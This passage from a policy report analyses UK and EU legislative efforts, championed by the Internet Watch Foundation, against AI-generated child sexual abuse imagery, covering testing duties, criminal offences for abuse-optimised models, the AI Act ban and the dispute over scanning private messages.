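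There are practical reasons to begin with a voluntary scheme. Testers may have to see and store illegal images, so they need secure systems and support for their staff. A small company or a volunteer project is unlikely to have either, and requiring every developer to run its own tests could put more people in contact with the material. Requiring developers to have an independent body test their models would avoid this problem, but that body would need enough staff and money to prevent long delays. Fava's warning about complexity concerned chatbot regulation in general, but it would also apply to a testing duty, because Parliament would have to decide which models the duty covered and what counted as passing.

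Even if compulsory testing shows that an open model resists misuse at release, someone who downloads the model can retrain it and may undo its safeguards. A good test would therefore examine how easily the safeguards can be removed. Compulsory testing before release seems justified for large developers, which can afford it and whose models reach the most people. The case is weaker for small projects unless somebody else does the testing.

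### The demand for an AI Bill

The IWF's demand for safety by design goes further than a testing duty, because companies would also have to build in safeguards. Its head of policy was still calling for legislation in October 2026, good evidence that the government had not yet met the demand. In early December, no government AI Bill containing such a duty was publicly known.

Some parliamentarians want the same thing. In the Commons debate of 14 April, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), the Conservative MP Dame Caroline Dinenage asked for a safety-by-design approach, which she credited Kidron with suggesting, to keep harmful AI products off the market. She argued that technology companies will always put profits before users' safety.

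Parliament has already applied a version of this idea to "nudifying" tools. Under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, someone accused of making or supplying a generator of fake intimate images has a defence if they prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent its use without the consent of the person shown. This gives developers a legal reason to build in safeguards. But the section applies only to tools that a reasonable person would regard as made or supplied for that use, so most general-purpose image models would not need the defence.

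Ministers could use section 216A to move closer to safety by design. Regulations under it can cover the design of AI services as well as their operation, so they could require a company to assess the risk of abuse imagery before putting a new model on its website. A developer who only publishes a model for others to download is harder to regulate this way, because the power applies to internet services that can generate content, and a downloadable file is not a service. Covering that developer would probably require a new Act.

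## What has the IWF sought from the EU and other countries, and what has it got?

The IWF has won most of what it wanted from EU criminal law, though the new rules are not yet binding. It has got much less on the duties of online services, where a 2022 proposal is still held up by a dispute over private messages. The main result outside Europe is a voluntary 2023 statement.

### Two EU proposals

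The recast directive lists acts that member states must punish as crimes, and each state then has to write them into its own law. The Child Sexual Abuse Regulation (CSAR) would set out what online services must do to prevent, detect and report abuse material, and it would apply directly, without national legislation. The CSAR was still pending when negotiators agreed on the directive in June 2026 (MLex, *EU lawmakers broaden definition of child sexual abuse crimes*, 2026).

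The European Parliament adopted its position on the directive by 599 votes to 2, with 62 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children*. But the CSAR, which its opponents call "chat control", has divided the EU's institutions for four years.

The IWF wants both the directive and the CSAR. According to The Brussels Times' *'Alarming' surge in child sexual abuse images hosted in EU, report shows*, Derek Ray-Hill, the IWF's interim chief executive in 2025, called for the directive to criminalise AI-generated material, and the charity wanted the CSAR so that companies would search for abuse proactively.

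### What the institutions proposed for the directive

The European Commission drafts EU laws. The Council, which represents national governments, then negotiates the text with Parliament. The Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* is dated 6 February 2024. The Council agreed its version that December, and Parliament voted on its own version in June 2025.

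| | Commission, February 2024 | Council, December 2024 | Parliament, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI imagery | Wider definition of abuse material | Wider definition, with an exception for personal use | Offences of creating, possessing and sharing it, with no such exception |
| Optimised models | No offence in the recitals on abuse material | No offence in the recitals on abuse material | Apparently an offence |
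| Guides | Covered | Producing, offering, sharing or possessing them | Apparently covered |

The IWF said in July 2025 that EU law did not yet "explicitly address" synthetic imagery. The directive now in force, from 2011, doesn't mention AI, but it covers "realistic images" of children, which include AI pictures that pass for photographs. The Commission wanted to add "reproductions and representations" so that the law would clearly cover deepfakes and later technologies.

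The early texts did less about models. The recitals (introductory reasons) on abuse material in *The draft Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2024) treat AI applications as a source of images and propose no offence for the applications themselves. Parliament seems to have gone further, since the IWF asked the Council to "align" with it by criminalising models and guides, although Euronews (2025) described Parliament's vote mainly in terms of imagery.

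The Council's wording on guides covers instructions for abusing children in any form, with a defence for legitimate purposes. One of its examples is a worried parent who shares a manual with another parent. It is less clear whether the wording covers a guide that deals only with generating images. One recital mentions manuals on committing any offence in the directive, and producing abuse material is one of those offences, so a prosecutor could argue that such a guide is covered.

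### The exception for personal use

On 11 July 2025 the IWF (2025) warned that the Council's version contained a "deeply concerning loophole" that would let people possess AI-generated abuse imagery for "personal use".

Because a directive sets minimum standards, the exception would have left each member state free not to punish private possession, but would not have legalised anything by itself. The 2011 directive already gives states this choice for realistic images that someone makes and keeps solely for private use, provided that no sexual images of real children were used to make them and there is no risk of dissemination.

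If the Council kept those conditions, the exception was narrower than the IWF made it sound. An image from a model trained on photographs of real victims would probably fail the first condition. But police would often have only the image, and no way to establish what the model was trained on.

The case for an exception is that criminal law should punish harm to other people, and a wholly invented picture that nobody else sees harms no one. This argument is strongest when the child is imaginary, but it fails if the child is recognisable. It is also weakened by a recital in the text that governments approved in the Council, which warns that people who look at this material, including realistic fakes as well as recordings of real abuse, often go on to abuse children in person.

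In the IWF's *No Loopholes* (2025), published that September, the charity gave four reasons for rejecting the exception:

- Police would struggle to tell personal use from distribution when one person may hold hundreds of generated images.
- Viewing the material can escalate offending.
- Models trained on abuse imagery harm known victims again.
- Legal ambiguity slows down platforms and police when they need to act.

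The best argument is the harm to known victims, because it does not depend on what the viewer does next. The point about distinguishing personal use is also good, since the number of images on a computer is weak evidence of whether the owner shares them. The argument about platforms is weaker for social networks, where anyone who posts an image has already gone beyond personal use, but it has some force for private cloud storage. The problem with the claim about escalation is again that the IWF cited research without naming any.

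Sexton's role was to describe the technology. At a briefing in Brussels on 1 July 2025, he warned of "highly realistic abuse imagery being generated with minimal technical skill", according to the IWF's *EU Parliament leads the way in tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2025). The IWF and his colleagues called for the exception to be dropped. Hannah Swirsky, the head of policy, told the same event that no abuse material is harmless, and Ray-Hill and Kerry Smith, the next chief executive, publicly urged the Council to give way.

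### The agreement of June 2026

Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 22 June 2026. The deal would criminalise designing, adapting or distributing AI systems intended to generate abuse material, according to Digital Watch's *EU agrees tougher child protection rules against AI-generated abuse*. The IWF (2026) welcomed the deal the next day and said it also covered supplying such systems, possessing AI-generated imagery and instruction manuals.

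That is most of what the IWF wanted, but in September 2025 it had also asked for a ban on possessing these models. Neither its statement nor Digital Watch's summary lists possession among the acts the deal covers. If the final text leaves it out, someone who has downloaded an optimised model but made no images could be committing an offence in England, once the UK offence starts, but not in an EU country that does only the minimum. The IWF had also wanted a specific ban on training any model with abuse imagery. The deal would cover this when the aim is to build a generator, but perhaps not when a developer carelessly leaves such images in a large data set.

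The personal-use exception has probably been removed. The IWF stopped complaining about it, and so did the European Child Sexual Abuse Legislation Advocacy Group (ECLAG), a coalition of more than 70 organisations whose steering group includes the IWF. ECLAG's statement on the deal (2026) regretted missed opportunities on prevention, the grooming of teenagers and support for victims, but did not mention the exception. This evidence is indirect, as ECLAG was still waiting for the final text.

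No member state has to apply the EU rule on abuse manuals yet, although the liberal ALDE Party's *Justice for victims as EU takes steps to end child sexual abuse* (2026) announced that anyone who possesses, distributes or produces one "now faces" up to two years in prison. The liberal MEP Hilde Vautmans called the offence a firm demand that Parliament had "pushed through", although the Council's 2024 text already said that possessing such instructions should be punishable.

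Parliament's civil liberties committee approved the deal on 4 November 2026, according to *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children* from BILL, an automated legislation tracker. The EPP Group, the centre-right group that led the negotiations for Parliament, also refers to the committee's endorsement in *Justice for child sexual abuse victims must not expire*. The full Parliament and the Council still have to adopt the text, and no final vote was publicly known in early December. Member states will then need time to change their laws, which the IWF wants them to do "swiftly and in full".

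The IWF presented its figures for the first half of 2026 as a reason for EU action. It renewed its call for binding legislation requiring companies to build AI systems that cannot produce abuse imagery, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026). The directive would not require this of companies that make ordinary image generators because, like the UK offence, it targets only systems built for abuse.

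### The ban in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on developing and selling AI systems, may come closer. On 16 June 2026 Parliament gave final approval to amendments banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, as The Sofia Globe reported in *European Parliament approves AI Act amendments, ‘nudifier’ ban* (2026). The vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, but it is weak evidence of MEPs' views on the ban because the same package postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028.

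The 2026 changes include a prohibition, but how much it adds depends on its scope. If it covers only systems built to produce abuse imagery, it mostly repeats the directive, with regulatory action instead of prison sentences. If it also covers general-purpose systems that lack adequate safeguards, it would give the IWF much of what it means by safety by design. The European Parliament's *AI Act* press release announced a ban on "AI-assisted creation of child sexual abuse material", which could mean either.

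In March 2026, Smith had made a more practical request in the IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026). She wanted the AI Act to help companies test their models with "designated authorities like the IWF". Testing raises the same legal problem in the EU as in Britain, because a test can produce an illegal image. The Council's draft of the directive lets each member state decide whether to authorise charities to handle abuse material, so the IWF could be allowed to help in some countries but not in others.

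### The regulation and private messages

The Commission proposed the CSAR on 11 May 2022, but governments agreed a partial negotiating position only on 26 November 2025, according to the Council of the EU (2026). By June 2026 the dispute was about who should be scanned. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026), which draws on leaked documents, reports that the Council wanted to let services choose to scan all users, while Parliament wanted to require them to scan suspects. Negotiators were still working on open issues in the first chapter at their eleventh technical meeting, on 19 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

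In November 2025 the IWF said that voluntary detection was not enough. On 14 September 2026, as talks resumed, it launched a deliberately "provocative" petition in Brussels, the "Petition No One Would Sign", to press for a strong regulation. No agreement was publicly known in early December.

Meanwhile, a temporary exemption from EU privacy rules had let companies scan messages voluntarily, but it expired in April 2026. Before it did, the IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* warned that AI imagery would circulate "unchecked" and that the EU had "effectively given the green light" to sharing it. The warning about detection was reasonable, because companies no longer knew whether they could lawfully scan messages. The "green light" was an exaggeration, because the end of the exemption did not make any images legal.

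In July 2026 the European Parliament backed a narrower exemption that excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, according to its *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*. Parliament had amended the Council's text, so governments had to accept the changes before the exemption could take effect. It is unclear whether they have, although CyberInsider reported that the vote restored the old framework.

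Privacy campaigners object that scanning inspects everyone's private messages to find a few offenders. AI imagery strengthens their objection, because hash matching misses newly generated pictures. To find these in private chats, a company needs a classifier, which will sometimes flag an innocent family photograph that a stranger may then review.

For encrypted services the IWF proposes "upload prevention", checking a picture before the app encrypts and sends it. The IWF's *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse Imagery in E2EE Environments* presents this as a way to stop abuse imagery while protecting privacy. That is a fair answer for known images, because the phone only has to compare hashes and nobody reads the message. It's a poor answer for new AI images because the phone would have to run a classifier, which would again produce false alarms.

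Victims also have an interest in privacy. At the Brussels briefing where Sexton spoke, the MEP Veronika Cifrová Ostrihoňová quoted a survivor who had asked, "What about mine?" AI makes this concern more serious, because a model can keep producing new pictures of a child whose original images police found years ago. Victims' privacy is a good reason to look for the material, but it doesn't make classifiers more accurate.

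### When the model, the host and the user are in different countries

Suppose someone in one country trains a model on a victim's images, a company in a second country hosts it and a man in Britain downloads it. UK police could arrest the man once the offence is in force. They would need help from the second country to get the model deleted, but its authorities may have no power to act if such models are legal there. Other people could then keep downloading it.

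The IWF, a British charity, puts so much work into EU law because much of the abuse material it finds is hosted in the EU. It traced 63% of the abuse webpages it identified in 2025 to hosts in member states, according to its *AI-generated child abuse material surges in Europe, data shows* (2026). The figure covers abuse material of all kinds, and a server's location doesn't show where the offender lives.

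Few if any other countries appear to have followed Britain in criminalising optimised models. The IWF acknowledges that many EU states have robust laws on AI-generated imagery, but those laws do not necessarily cover the models that produce it. The directive would matter more than any single national law because it would extend an offence like Britain's to most of the EU.

### What governments and companies signed

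Before the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the IWF worked with the Home Secretary on a joint statement. Its 27 signatories included TikTok, Snap, the image-model developer Stability AI and the governments of the United States and Australia, according to Swirsky's *Global leaders and AI developers can act now to prioritise child safety* (2025). They agreed that AI must develop in a way that serves "the common good of protecting children from sexual abuse across all nations".

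The statement is not legally binding, so no regulator or court could enforce it against a company that signed it and then released an unsafe model. But by signing it, a major AI developer and several governments publicly accepted that the problem existed, at a time when the IWF had found few of the images.

The subject then received less attention at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, where leaders concentrated on economic benefits. Swirsky complained that child safety was "largely absent". She asked developers to build in safeguards and test their models rigorously, and said the UK's planned AI Bill was the best way to require this. These requests were hers and the IWF's, and Sexton is not publicly known to have made any of his own at either summit.
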